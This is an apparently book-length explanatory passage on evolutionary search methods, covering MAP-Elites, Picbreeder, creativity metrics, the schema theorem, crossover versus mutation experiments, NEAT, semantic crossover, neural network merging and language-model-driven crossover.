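Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced a compromise in 2015, in *Illuminating Search Spaces by Mapping Elites*. Their method, MAP-Elites, uses a score but makes candidates compete only against others of the same kind:

1. The designer chooses a few features of a candidate and divides their possible values into cells.
2. The program creates some random candidates, scores them and puts each in the cell that matches its features.
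3. If two candidates belong in the same cell, only the better one stays.
4. The program picks an occupied cell at random, mutates the candidate in it, and scores the result.
5. The new candidate goes into its own cell if that cell is empty or holds something worse. Then the program repeats step 4.

MAP-Elites can sort the four delivery schedules from the beginning by how many deliveries van 1 makes, keeping the fastest schedule in each cell. X (150 minutes) and W (180) both give van 1 three deliveries, so X stays. Z (160) and Y (220) both give it four, so Z stays. Flipping the first digit of X, 121212, gives 221212, which takes 170 minutes. A hill climber would reject this slower schedule, but MAP-Elites keeps it because it gives van 1 only two deliveries and that cell is empty. Flipping the second digit of 221212 then gives 211212, which takes 140 minutes, the best possible time. No single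 flip improves X, but MAP-Elites can reach the best time in two flips because it keeps the slower schedule in between.

The designer also gets a collection of solutions instead of just one. In a 2015 study in *Nature*, Antoine Cully, Clune and colleagues mapped about 13,000 ways for a six-legged robot to walk. When they damaged the robot, it used the map to find a working gait in less than two minutes.

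A designer has to specify more for MAP-Elites than for novelty search, because MAP-Elites requires both features and a score. The number of features also has to be small, because ten features with ten levels each would make ten billion cells.

### People as the scorer

A search can also do without a written target if a person chooses which candidates to breed from. Secretan, Beato and colleagues, in *Picbreeder*, call this interactive evolution and consider it a natural choice when quality is subjective or hard to express formally. Their website, also called Picbreeder, ran from 2008 until about 2016. Visitors picked the pictures they liked from a page of 15 and got 15 new ones bred from their choices. They could also publish a picture for others to breed from. A small neural network generated each picture by computing every pixel's shade or colour from its position. Users bred pictures of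 butterflies, cars, faces and a well-known skull.

The weakness of this method is that one person can judge only so many candidates before getting tired or bored, as Lehman and Miikkulainen point out. Picbreeder spread the work over many people, but a musician working alone can't do that. In the 1990s, John Biles built GenJam, a program that evolves jazz solos, and trained it by listening to the solos and pressing one key for good and another for bad. He called the listening step the fitness bottleneck, because nobody can skim a solo. At 120 beats a minute, a four-bar phrase lasts eight seconds. Listening to 500 phrases, the smallest population that Poli and colleagues recommend, would take 67 minutes, and fifty generations would take over 55 hours.

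Biles tried and failed to train a neural network to do the scoring for him. In 2001 he removed the scoring. The new version started with phrases from published jazz solos and combined them in ways that rarely produced a bad phrase. It still relied on his judgement of what sounds good, but through the starting material and the rules for combining it rather than through a scorer.

### Trying to breed the skull again

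In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) took six pictures from Picbreeder's collection and set them as targets for the same evolutionary software. The score measured how closely a candidate matched the target, pixel by pixel. Each target had 20 runs, with 150 pictures per generation and up to 30,000 generations.

| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that matched it |
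|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 of 20 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 |

Picbreeder's users reached the skull through 74 generations of 15 pictures, or about 1,100 in all. A failed run went through 4.5 million.

Woolley and Stanley argue that a better way of comparing pictures would not have helped the search find the skull. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and people chose them because they liked them. A more accurate measure of resemblance to a skull would give these shapes even lower scores.

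The comparison is less fair than it looks, though. Nobody on Picbreeder had been trying to make a skull. Users found thousands of pictures among a vast number of possible ones, and the researchers picked six afterwards. Almost any search would have trouble finding the same six again. Even Woolley and Stanley consider it virtually impossible for a person to breed the skull again from scratch. They reply that Picbreeder's real achievement was to produce interesting pictures consistently. That seems right, but the comparison still does not support the separate claim that ignoring a target is a good way to reach it. The maze experiment does support that claim.

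A fixed target can work with a different search method. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues used gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, to train a network of fixed structure to output the skull. The network reproduced the picture exactly.

Inside, however, the two networks were very different. In the Picbreeder network, changing a single connection could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while similar changes in the trained network wrecked the picture. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that large AI models have the same disorganised structure and that it limits their creativity, but their evidence comes from networks that each draw one picture. Gradient descent also needed the finished skull to compare against, so it could only reproduce a picture that someone had already found.

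### Measuring creativity

If a program could measure creativity, a search could maximise it. The usual definition of creativity requires both novelty and value. A random string of notes is almost certainly new, and a copy of a Mozart sonata is valuable, but neither is creative. The philosopher Margaret Boden also distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history.

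In 2007, Graeme Ritchie turned requirements like these into 18 criteria for judging a program by its output. They compare the set of results, R, with the inspiring set, I, which contains the examples that influenced the program. They also use two ratings from 0 to 1, one for how typical a result is of its kind and one for its value. Three of the criteria ask whether

- the average value of the results is high;
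- a large share of the results have a high value;
- few of the results are copies, so that 1 − |I ∩ R| / |R| is high.

In *A Reductio Ad Absurdum Experiment in Sufficiency for Evaluating (Computational) Creative Systems*, Ventura tested the criteria with an imaginary program called RASTER. It fills a grid of 450 by 350 pixels with random black and white dots and compares the result with a random picture from the web, converted to black and white. It outputs the dots if the two are nearly identical and otherwise tries again. The number of possible grids has more than 47,000 digits, so nobody could wait long enough for a result.

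Ventura used a single rating, how recognisable a picture is, for both typicality and value. He also gave RASTER no inspiring set, so most of the criteria became redundant or meaningless. The three listed above still applied, and RASTER met all of them. A second program, iRASTER, starts from example pictures and alters them, which makes it faster. It met six of the seven criteria that applied to it.

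Ventura is sure that RASTER isn't creative but less sure about iRASTER. He suggests also counting how many drafts a program throws away and how many of Ritchie's 18 criteria apply to it. Ritchie offered the criteria as tools for analysis and never claimed that meeting them was enough to make a program creative.

A simpler fault of RASTER is that everything it outputs closely matches a picture already on the web. It passes the copying test only because its inspiring set is empty, which leaves nothing to compare its outputs with. Any measure of novelty depends on what it compares a candidate with, whether that is Ritchie's inspiring set, Lehman and Stanley's archive or a reviewer's memory. Co-Scientist's reviewer, for example, gave published ideas high marks for novelty until it could search the literature.

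### Language models as judges of interest

Language models are trained on a great deal of text that reflects what people find interesting, so several groups have tried using them instead of a formula to judge what is interesting. OMNI, which Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman and colleagues introduced in 2023, chooses practice tasks for a reinforcement learning agent. An agent that picks tasks only because it can still improve at them may keep practicing dull variations, such as collecting one more stone than last time. OMNI prompts a language model with a description of what the agent can already do and uses the model's answer to decide which tasks would be interesting next.

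Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback (QDAIF), also from 2023, applies the idea of MAP-Elites to writing. A language model writes variations on a text, rates their quality and places each one, for example, on a scale from romance to horror. This removes the need for a formula to identify horror stories, but a reader may see no real difference between two stories that the model puts in different cells.

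*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes an LLM-driven evolutionary search that filters out near-copies of earlier programs before running them. The system converts each new program into a list of numbers and measures its similarity to earlier programs. If the highest similarity is above 0.95, it asks a language model whether the new program is meaningfully different. On the circle-packing problem, rejecting near-copies by similarity alone helped substantially, and asking the model as well added little. Novelty here is only a means to a higher score, and Lange and colleagues say the system is limited to problems with a well-defined numerical objective.

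Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, gave a model much more freedom. They rebuilt Picbreeder and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can read images, take the place of the users. It chose pictures to breed over 20 generations, published one with a title, and started again, 2,000 times in each run. Nobody gave it a target. The team then measured how closely the published pictures came to depicting 1,824 everyday things, and how widely the pictures and their captions varied. Higher is better in every column:

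| Who chose | Everyday things | Variety of pictures | Variety of captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Gemini | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Gemini, with a quarter of its choices made at random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| Gemini, with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Picbreeder's users | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

On its own, the model produced more recognisable pictures than random selection did, but they were hardly more varied. It kept breeding from the same few pictures and published dozens of versions of the same fox. People also made bigger jumps between subjects. One human line of descent went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car, while the model's went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a bonnet ornament and then a car.

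Giving the model a different written personality for each session, drawn from a pool of 1,000, seems to bring it level with people, and in the last column it beats them. But 10–20% of the pictures made this way were fine-grained, meaningless patterns that almost never appeared in the other settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the captions, and it apparently described each pattern differently. Earle and colleagues compare these patterns to pictures that fool an image classifier. This is an example of Goodhart's law affecting a measure of novelty, even though nobody had told the model to maximise that measure.

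The model's ratings of its own collection had a similar problem. In one run where it could see its last ten steps, every picture on the top-rated list was a drinks can lid seen from above, with a perfect rating of 5.00, according to Earle and colleagues' web page *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026). A newer model may not fix this, since Gemini 3 Pro did worse than 2.5 and focused more on refining its favourites. The study covers only one kind of picture and a few models, and its measures are rough, but someone looking at the two collections would probably reach the same conclusion.

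### Good ideas on paper

The value of a research idea, unlike that of a picture, depends on what happens when somebody carries it out. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared ideas from a language model with ideas from experts. More than 100 researchers in natural language processing wrote ideas or reviewed them without knowing where they came from. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel but slightly less feasible than the experts'. However, of the 4,000 ideas the model generated on a topic, only about 200 were distinct.

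In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers had 43 experts carry out randomly assigned ideas from the model and from humans. Each expert spent more than 100 hours on a project and wrote a short paper about it, which other experts reviewed blind. Scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ones. The model's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

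Selection on an imperfect score would produce some of this fall anyway, because the model's ideas were the top-ranked ones from a large pool, whereas the experts wrote one idea each. With only 43 projects, it is unclear whether the human ideas were better in the end. The evidence is stronger that the model's ideas fell further, which means that a search guided by ratings of written proposals would select for apparent quality that partly disappears when the ideas are carried out. Scoring each idea after carrying it out would be much more accurate, but at 100 hours per idea, a search that needed 25,000 scorings would take 2.5 million hours of expert work.

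## What it means to combine two solutions

When scoring one candidate takes 100 hours, a search has little time for bad ones, so how it generates new candidates matters. If two candidates have different strengths, mutation can combine those strengths only by rediscovering one of them. Crossover could combine them in one step by giving a child the good part of each parent.

With the delivery schedules, one cut gave the best possible schedule and another gave a child worse than either parent. Crossover is worth using only if the good children make up for the bad ones and mutation couldn't have found the good ones with as little computation.

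### The schema theorem

John Holland's case for crossover starts from patterns that he called schemas. A schema fixes some positions of a string and leaves the rest open, marked with asterisks. In the delivery problem, `****12` covers every schedule that gives the 60-minute delivery to van 1 and the 70-minute delivery to van 2. We would expect these schedules to score well on average because they separate the two longest deliveries. Each of a string's six digits can be fixed or open, so every string matches 64 schemas, and scoring one schedule gives a little evidence about all of them.

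The schema theorem gives a lower limit on the average number of candidates that will match a schema H in the next generation:

E[m(H, t+1)] ≥ m(H, t) · f(H, t)/f̄(t) · (1 − p_c · δ(H)/(l − 1)) · (1 − p_m)^o(H).

- m(H, t) is the number of candidates that match H in generation t.
- f(H, t) is the average score of those candidates, and f̄(t) is the average score of the whole population.
- p_c is the chance that crossover makes a given child, l is the length of the string, and δ(H) is the distance between the first and last fixed positions of H. A random cut falls between those positions with probability δ(H)/(l − 1).
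- p_m is the chance that mutation flips a given digit, and o(H) is the number of fixed positions, all of which have to escape mutation.

This version assumes fitness-proportionate selection and crossover with a single cut. To apply it to the four schedules, subtract each one's minutes from 300, which gives an average score of 122.5. X and Z match ****12, and they average 145. If p_c is 0.9 and p_m is 0.01, the next four schedules should include at least

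2 · (145/122.5) · (1 − 0.9 · 1/5) · 0.99² ≈ 1.9

that match, on average. For the schema 1****2, which W, X and Z all match, the limit is only 0.33, because every possible cut falls between its two fixed digits. The true average is about 2.8. Most of the parents match this schema, and two matching parents always produce a matching child unless a mutation intervenes, but the theorem counts every such cut as a loss.

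Crossover appears in the theorem's formula only as a way of losing good schemas, and the guarantee is strongest when p_c is zero, so the theorem does not prove that crossover works. Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992), in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, point out that it does not address how a search discovers new schemas. It also covers only one generation at a time, and a schema that beats the average in one generation may not do so once the rest of the population has improved. Later work, such as Poli and McPhee (2000), in *Exact GP Schema Theory for Headless Chicken Crossover and Subtree Mutation*, replaced the lower bound with exact expected numbers for some operators, but those don't show that a search will beat a simpler method.

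The building-block hypothesis is the separate claim that crossover builds good candidates by joining short, high-scoring schemas into longer ones that score higher still. Many researchers inferred from this that genetic algorithms would beat hill climbers on a wide range of hard problems. Mitchell and colleagues called that inference a "folk theorem" with no firm theory behind it.

### The Royal Road

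Holland and his two colleagues then designed a problem that should suit crossover perfectly. In the version called R1, a candidate is a string of 64 bits, divided into eight blocks of eight. Each block earns 8 points if all its bits are ones and 0 otherwise, so the best string scores 64. The blocks are short and never conflict, since each block's score doesn't depend on the others.

Mitchell, Holland and Forrest ran a genetic algorithm and three hill climbers on R1, 200 times each, in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?* The genetic algorithm needed 61,334 scorings on average. Two of the hill climbers, which moved only when flipping a bit raised the score, never succeeded within 256,000 scorings. The third flipped one random bit at a time and kept the change unless it lowered the score. It needed 6,179 scorings, about a tenth as many as the genetic algorithm.

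The hill climbers performed differently because only some accepted ties. A block with seven ones scores no more than a block with none, so a climber that accepts only improvements soon gets stuck, while one that also accepts ties can keep changing bits until it happens to complete a block.

The genetic algorithm had a problem known in the paper as hitchhiking. When a string completes a block, its score jumps and its descendants soon fill much of the population. They also inherit any 0s it had in its other blocks. If nearly every possible partner has the same 0s, crossover can't supply the missing 1s.

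The group also worked out how fast crossover could be in principle. The successful hill climber needs an average of 301.2 scorings to complete a single eight-bit block. With eight blocks, it wastes more and more flips on blocks it has already finished, so it should need roughly

301.2 · 8 · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) ≈ 6,549,

which is close to the measured figure. Now imagine an ideal genetic algorithm that knows which blocks matter. It draws a completely random string each time and copies any new finished block into a saved string. Each block appears in one random string out of 256, and the search for all eight goes on at once, so the total is about

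256 · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) ≈ 696.

The ideal algorithm is about nine times faster than the hill climber, but it is unusable in practice because it requires knowing in advance which parts of a solution are good. A real search has to infer this from the scores given to whole candidates, which is the credit assignment problem.

A real algorithm can get closer to the ideal if good blocks spread slowly enough for the population to stay varied. The group therefore changed the score in a harder 128-bit problem, R4, so that a string starts with 1 point and gains only 0.2 each time it reaches a new level (one block, then certain pairs, fours and eights). Over 37 runs, the genetic algorithm reached the second and third levels much faster than the hill climber, and it reached the third about twice as often. Neither completed the fourth within a million scorings. So crossover seems to need a score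 designed to suit it, even on a problem made of perfect building blocks.

R1 is a toy problem, but hill climbers have also done well on problems that researchers had used crossover on. Juels and Wattenberg, in *Stochastic Hillclimbing as a Baseline Method for Evaluating Genetic Algorithms*, found that simple hill climbing matched or beat the published genetic methods on a job-scheduling problem and on the 11-multiplexer, where a program receives three address bits and eight data bits and has to return the data bit at that address.

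### Replacing a parent with a random one

A genetic algorithm differs from a hill climber in having a population as well as crossover, so comparing the two doesn't isolate what crossover contributes. In 1995, Terry Jones proposed a more direct test, which compares the usual algorithm with a version that replaces one parent in every crossover with a random string. The children change just as drastically, but they can no longer inherit anything useful from a second parent. If the search does equally well, crossover was acting only as a large mutation (a macromutation).

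Jones's thesis, *Evolutionary Algorithms, Fitness Landscapes and Search*, calls this the "headless chicken" test. Jones writes in *Crossover, Macromutation, and Population-based Search* that the test can expose cases where crossover seems useful but searching by macromutation without a population would do as well or better.

Angeline (1997), in *Subtree Crossover*, applied the test to genetic programming, where crossover swaps branches between program trees. Two versions that used a randomly generated parent did as well as ordinary crossover or better. Angeline concluded that the building-block hypothesis doesn't describe this kind of crossover, which is better modeled as a macromutation that takes its new material from the population.

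A tie in this test shows that the search gained nothing from the second parent on one problem, with one operator and one group of settings. A better way of combining the same parents might still have helped.

### Crossover and mutation on the same problems

Crossover's advantage over mutation depends a lot on the settings. Sean Luke and Lee Spector compared the two on four genetic programming problems in 1997, but the results had statistical flaws. They repeated the study with three times as much data in *A Revised Comparison of Crossover and Mutation in Genetic Programming* (1998). Crossover had some advantage with the right settings, mainly larger populations, but the difference was surprisingly small.

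White and Poulding (2009), in *A Rigorous Evaluation of Crossover and Mutation in Genetic Programming*, count the equivalent of 36,000 runs across those two studies. Their own comparison used millions, most of them to find good settings for each method on each problem separately. For crossover they tried 19,683 combinations of settings, and for mutation 59,049. Then they ran each tuned method 500 times per problem. Here is the chance that a randomly chosen crossover run beats a randomly chosen mutation run, with ties counted as half:

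| Problem | Chance that crossover wins |
|---|---|
| Fit x⁴ + x³ + x² + x | 76% |
| Fit x⁵ − 2x³ + x | 49% |
| Two boxes | 54% |
| Ant following a trail | 53% |
| 11-multiplexer | 94% |
| Lawnmower | 59% |

White and Poulding required a difference to be both statistically significant and reasonably large, and only the first problem and the multiplexer qualified. They conclude that crossover does not significantly outperform mutation on most of the problems. That is accurate, but the results in their table are more favorable to crossover than the conclusion suggests. Crossover was never clearly worse, and on the multiplexer it beat mutation almost every time. However, their mutation operator was restricted, and a more flexible one might do better.

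The multiplexer result also seems to contradict Juels and Wattenberg, whose hill climber did well on the same problem without crossover. But a hill climber with its own mutation rule is a different method from a population of trees with White and Poulding's rule. "Mutation" covers so many operators that beating one of them is weak evidence about the others.

Tuning mattered about as much as the choice of operator. White and Poulding found that tuned crossover was clearly better than the same algorithm with its usual default settings on three of the six problems.

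Better mutation operators have since strengthened the case against crossover. In *Program Synthesis using Uniform Mutation by Addition and Deletion*, Helmuth, McPhee and Spector (2018) evolved programs for 25 exercises from introductory programming textbooks. Their operator has a 9% chance of inserting a random instruction next to each existing one, then about an 8% chance of deleting each instruction. Ordinary mutation replaces instructions, so to turn ABC into ADC it has to swap B for D in one step. Separate insertions and deletions can also get there through ABDC, ADBC or AC.

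They ran each exercise 100 times and counted a run as a success only if the program also passed unseen tests. The new operator did significantly better than an earlier mix of crossover and mutation on nine exercises and significantly worse on none. When the task was to average a list of numbers, it succeeded in 88 runs, compared with 43 for the earlier mix.

Part of this gain came from making more changes. When the earlier mix mutated a program, it replaced only 1% of the instructions. Raising that to 9%, still without crossover, was enough to beat the mix significantly on six exercises. The group also tested crossover by letting it make half of the children. Successes fell from 87 to 62 on one exercise and from 88 to 74 on another, and went from 38 to 40 on a third.

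Helmuth and colleagues acknowledge that nobody may have found the right crossover for these programs yet. Their results also complicate Jones's doubts about keeping a population. With a population of 1,000 programs, the three exercises had 87, 38 and 88 successes. With a population of ten and the same total number of programs tried, they had 7, 0 and 2. The selection method picked parents for doing well on different test cases, so a large population could preserve several partial solutions even though the search never combined them.

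### Why good parts stop working

R1's blocks are worth 8 points wherever they appear, but parts of real solutions rarely behave like that. Suppose the right postal charge for a parcel of weight w is 5 + 2w. One parent, 3 + 2w, has the right branch, 2w, and the other, 5 + 8/w, has the right constant. If crossover replaces the w in the second parent with 2w, the child is 5 + 8/(2w), or 5 + 4/w. The branch still computes 2w, but it is now in the denominator, so the charge falls as parcels get heavier.

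In some representations, even the meaning of a part can change when it moves. Grammatical evolution writes a program as a list of numbers, each of which selects one of the options at the next choice the grammar offers. In a small grammar from Harper and Blair's *A Structure Preserving Crossover In Grammatical Evolution*, a 3 means "west" if the next choice is between four directions, but "continue" if it is between ending the program and continuing it. Inserting a few numbers can therefore change the meaning of everything after them, which researchers call the ripple effect.

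Harper and Blair fix this by recording what each number was used to choose and swapping only complete parts that fill the same role, such as one whole condition for another. They compared this operator with 11 others on a simulated taxi that has to collect and deliver a passenger. Over 50 runs each, the new operator scored significantly higher than all the others, including three that filled part of the string with random bits.

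This is some of the best experimental evidence for preserving structure, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the second parent and how much from leaving the rest of the program intact. The random-fill operators ignored the program's structure, so they were fair controls for ordinary two-cut crossover, which did no better than its own control, much as Angeline had found. But they weren't fair controls for the new operator. A fairer control would have replaced a whole condition with a random whole condition.

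Combining two neural networks can produce a broken child even when the parents are the same solution. Suppose a network has three hidden units that do jobs A, B and C. Listing them in the order C, B, A, with their connections, gives a network that behaves identically. But a child that takes its first two units from (A, B, C) and its third from (C, B, A) is (A, B, A), which does one job twice and has lost C. Three units have six equivalent orders, and for 512 units the number of orders has more than 1,100 digits.

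### Matching parts by ancestry

NEAT, a method for evolving neural networks that Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen introduced in 2002, uses historical markings to match the connections of two networks. When mutation creates a new connection, NEAT gives it a serial number, which all its descendants keep. To cross two networks, NEAT lines up the connections that share a number and takes each one from either parent at random. Connections without a match come from the better parent. Picbreeder used a version of this method to breed its pictures.

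On a standard test, balancing two poles on a moving cart, NEAT had to score about 3,600 networks on average to find a solution. Without crossover it had to score about 5,600, so crossover reduced the number by roughly a third. Sorting networks into species mattered far more, because it lets a new structure compete mostly with similar ones while mutation adjusts its weights. Without species, NEAT had to score about 25,600 networks and failed in a quarter of the runs.

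NEAT's markings record where a connection came from, which is only a rough guide to what it does now. Two lineages can adapt the same inherited connection to different functions, and NEAT will still treat the two copies as interchangeable. If two lineages independently evolve the same useful structure in different generations, NEAT will give the two versions different markings and fail to match them.

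### Combining what programs do

Alberto Moraglio, Krzysztof Krawiec and Colin Johnson proposed in 2012 that crossover should combine the outputs of two programs instead of pieces of their code. For programs A and B that return numbers, their geometric semantic crossover builds the child

C(x) = r · A(x) + (1 − r) · B(x),

where r is a random number between 0 and 1.

Suppose the correct answers in two training cases are 10 and 20. Parent A returns 6 and 22, for a total error of 6. Parent B returns 16 and 24, for a total error of 10. With r = 0.5, the child returns 11 and 23, for a total error of 4. In the first case, one parent is too low and the other too high, so their errors partly cancel. In the second case, both parents are too high, so every mixture of them is too.

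The child can never be worse than the worse parent on the training cases. If y is the correct answer in a case, then

|C(x) − y| ≤ r · |A(x) − y| + (1 − r) · |B(x) − y|,

because the error of a mixture is at most the same mixture of the errors. Adding up all the cases, the child's total error is at most r times A's plus (1 − r) times B's, and a weighted average can't exceed the larger of the two. This requires the same r in every case. If r could vary with x, the child might follow A where A is wrong and B where B is wrong, and end up worse than both.

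Few other crossover operators come with any guarantee, but this guarantee is modest. A child that copied the worse parent would also satisfy it, and the guarantee applies only to the training data. Repeated crossover can also produce only outputs that lie between those already in the population. If every program returns a number that is too high, crossover alone will never fix that, so the search still depends on mutation.

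The main drawback is that each child contains both parents in full, so programs roughly double in size every generation. A program that starts with 10 instructions would grow to about 10 million after 20 generations and 10 quadrillion after 50. A computer can avoid writing these programs out by storing each child as r and links to its two parents. For 500 programs per generation over 50 generations, that takes about 25,000 entries. The search then runs quickly, but a person still can't read the resulting program.

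### Merging trained networks

The same kind of averaging, applied to the weights of neural networks, has become a practical way to combine trained models, but it has the same ordering problem. For example, a network can compute the absolute value of a number with two hidden units. One passes on positive inputs, and the other passes on negative inputs with the sign reversed, so their input weights are 1 and −1. A second network has the same units in the opposite order, with weights −1 and 1. Averaging the two networks makes both weights 0, so the merged network returns 0 for every input.

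Git Re-Basin, a method that Samuel Ainsworth, Jonathan Hayase and Siddhartha Srinivasa published in 2022, reorders the units of one network before averaging it with another. One version goes through the layers repeatedly and looks for the order of each layer's units that makes its weights most similar to the other network's. In the example, it would swap the two units back, and the average would work perfectly.

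To measure success, researchers use the loss barrier. If L is the error of a network, and θ_A and θ_B are the weights of the two parents, the barrier is

max over λ of L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)),

where λ runs from 0 to 1. Ainsworth and colleagues got it down to zero for two image classifiers that had been trained separately, but only by making the networks much wider than usual. Narrower networks still lost accuracy.

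Keller Jordan and colleagues traced much of the remaining loss to a drop in variance caused by averaging. If the outputs of two matched units each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.4, their average has a variance of only 0.7, and the signal shrinks further at each layer. Rescaling the merged units removed about three-quarters of the barrier for a standard network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

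A zero barrier means only that the child is about as good as its parents. Merging is more useful when the parents have learned different things, and it works best when they are fine-tuned copies of one pre-trained model. Such copies usually still have their units in the same order, so they need no realignment. NEAT also uses common ancestry to match corresponding parts. Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues found in 2022 that averaging several fine-tuned copies could produce a model more accurate than the best single copy, with no extra compute needed to run it.

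Copies trained on different tasks can still interfere. If one task raised a weight by 0.3 and another lowered it by 0.3, the average erases both changes. TIES-Merging, a 2023 method by Prateek Yadav and colleagues, discards the smallest changes, sets a direction for each weight, up or down, and averages only the changes in that direction.

In 2024, Takuya Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI merged a Japanese language model with two models trained for mathematics, all descended from the same base model. They used an evolutionary search to choose how much of each parent to use in each layer. The merged model solved 52% of a set of mathematics problems in Japanese, while the best parent solved 30%. This is close to what crossover was originally meant to do, because the task required two skills and no parent had both. But the search needed a way to score each combination, and the score came from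 other mathematics problems in Japanese.

### Problems where crossover provably helps

Mathematicians have also proved that crossover beats mutation on some problems. The best-known are the Jump functions. In one example, each candidate is a string of 40 bits, and its score rises with the number of ones up to 37. Strings with 38 or 39 ones score lower than all others, and the string of all ones scores highest. A search easily reaches 37 ones, but then has to get past the low-scoring strings to reach the best one.

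Mutation must flip the three remaining zeros at once and leave everything else alone. If each bit flips with a chance of 1/40, the probability is

(1/40)³ · (39/40)³⁷,

or about one in 163,000. Now take two parents that each have 37 ones, with their zeros in different places. For each bit, the child copies one parent or the other at random. The parents disagree in six places, and the child has to take the one each time, so the chance is 1/2⁶, or one in 64.

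If both parents have the same three zeros, though, there is no chance, because the child will have those zeros too. The advantage depends on keeping different partial solutions in the population, which hitchhiking prevented on R1. Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener first proved that crossover helps on Jump functions, but they had to assume that the algorithm used it very rarely. Duc-Cuong Dang and colleagues later proved that it also gives a speed-up at ordinary rates, because crossover and mutation together can keep the population varied enough without other help. With a suitable population size, crossing a gap of k bits in a string of n takes at most on the order of n^(k−1) · log n scorings, compared with n^k for mutation alone.

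Crossover can help even when both parents come from the same lineage. The (1+(λ,λ)) genetic algorithm makes heavily mutated copies of one parent, picks the best, and crosses it with the original parent. The child can keep the helpful changes and undo the harmful ones. This algorithm did well on random logical conditions.

These proofs settle whether crossover can ever help, but they concern problems whose structure was specified in advance. On a new problem, the designer has to decide which features a child should inherit. For a van's route, the sequence of stops might matter most, which favours an operator that preserves neighbouring pairs. If customers have fixed time slots, each stop's position in the route may matter more, and the same operator could ruin a good schedule. Radcliffe's *The Algebra of Genetic Algorithms* shows how to derive a representation and its operators from a formal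 statement of which candidates count as alike. The derivation is mechanical, but writing that statement requires enough knowledge of the problem.

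## Combining ideas with language models

A language model can combine two candidates without a formal statement of what their child should inherit. The designer puts both parents in a prompt and asks for something that keeps the best of each, and doesn't have to choose a cut point or match up corresponding parts. This works for anything people can write down, including programs, stories and research plans.

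However, the designer no longer has a record of which parent supplied each part of the result. When a program cuts two delivery strings after the second digit, it can record the source of each digit in the child. A language model's answer may resemble both parents, one or neither, and two readers could disagree about which.

### Conceptual blending

The best-known theory of how people combine ideas is conceptual blending, which Gilles Fauconnier and Mark Turner developed in the 1990s and set out in *The Way We Think* (2002). In their account, a person finds correspondences between two concepts and carries some features of each into a new concept, the blend.

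"House" and "boat" can be blended in at least two ways. If the boat corresponds to the house, the result is a houseboat, which has a kitchen but no foundations. If the boat corresponds to the person who lives in the house, the result is a boathouse. A blend can also have features that neither concept had. For example, the owner of a houseboat can move to another town without changing homes.

The hard part for a program is choosing which features to keep. If two concepts have ten features each and a blend can keep or drop each one, there are 2²⁰ possible blends, or about a million, and most make no sense. Fauconnier and Turner list principles that good blends tend to follow, such as forming a coherent whole and letting people work out what went into them. But these principles describe blends people have already made, and a program needs criteria it can calculate.

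In the 2000s, Francisco Câmara Pereira built Divago, a program that used a genetic algorithm to search for blends of concepts such as horse and bird. Before Divago could search, he had to define a good blend by turning Fauconnier and Turner's principles into scoring formulas and giving each one a weight. Someone also had to write out the concepts as lists of relations, and the program could not carry over a feature missing from the lists.

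### Parents in a prompt

Language models have already learned a lot about which features go together. In *Language Model Crossover* (2023), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used this knowledge with a simple method. They listed a few good candidates in a prompt, let the model continue the list, and treated what it wrote next as the child of those candidates. The same method worked on bit strings, formulas, English sentences, prompts for image generators and Python programs.

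The prompt did not tell the model to combine anything. Meyerson and colleagues compare the method to algorithms that estimate what good candidates have in common and then draw new ones from that estimate. The method is therefore closer to asking for another candidate like the existing ones than to taking one part from each parent.

In the earlier example of postal charges, the right formula was 5 + 2w, and the parents were 3 + 2w and 5 + 8/w. Swapping branches put 2w in the denominator. A language model would be less likely to make that mistake, because it was trained on text about postal charges, in which heavier parcels usually cost more. For the same reason, it would be more likely to choose 2w than 8/w. But general knowledge isn't enough to determine whether the fixed charge should be 3 or 5.

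Later systems explicitly prompt a language model to combine candidates. *AutoICE* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes C programs together with formal statements of what the programs do. A candidate gets one point for passing basic checks and another if a verifier can prove that the code matches the statements. For crossover, the system gives a model two candidates with their verification reports and prompts it to compare them, explain why each passed or failed, and rewrite the first so that it gains the strengths of the second. The designer doesn't define what counts as a strength, so the model has to choose what to take.

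### Checking what a child inherited

In *EvoMaestro*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight engineers and researchers about an existing tool for following LLM-driven evolutionary search. The participants could see every program's code and score but struggled to tell what idea each program implemented. An expert on the research team had been copying programs into ChatGPT to find out. Two participants got the most help from short descriptions in which the model explained its own changes. Such descriptions are quicker to read than code, but a model can describe a combination that its code doesn't contain.

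Researchers can also compare what parents and children do. Le and Van (2026), in *Semantic Evolution over Populations for LLM-Guided Automated Program Repair*, tried this with EvolRepair, a system that evolves candidate fixes for faulty programs. They counted a child as a combination if, for each parent, it passed at least one test that only that parent had passed. They excluded groups in which at least one parent had no such test.

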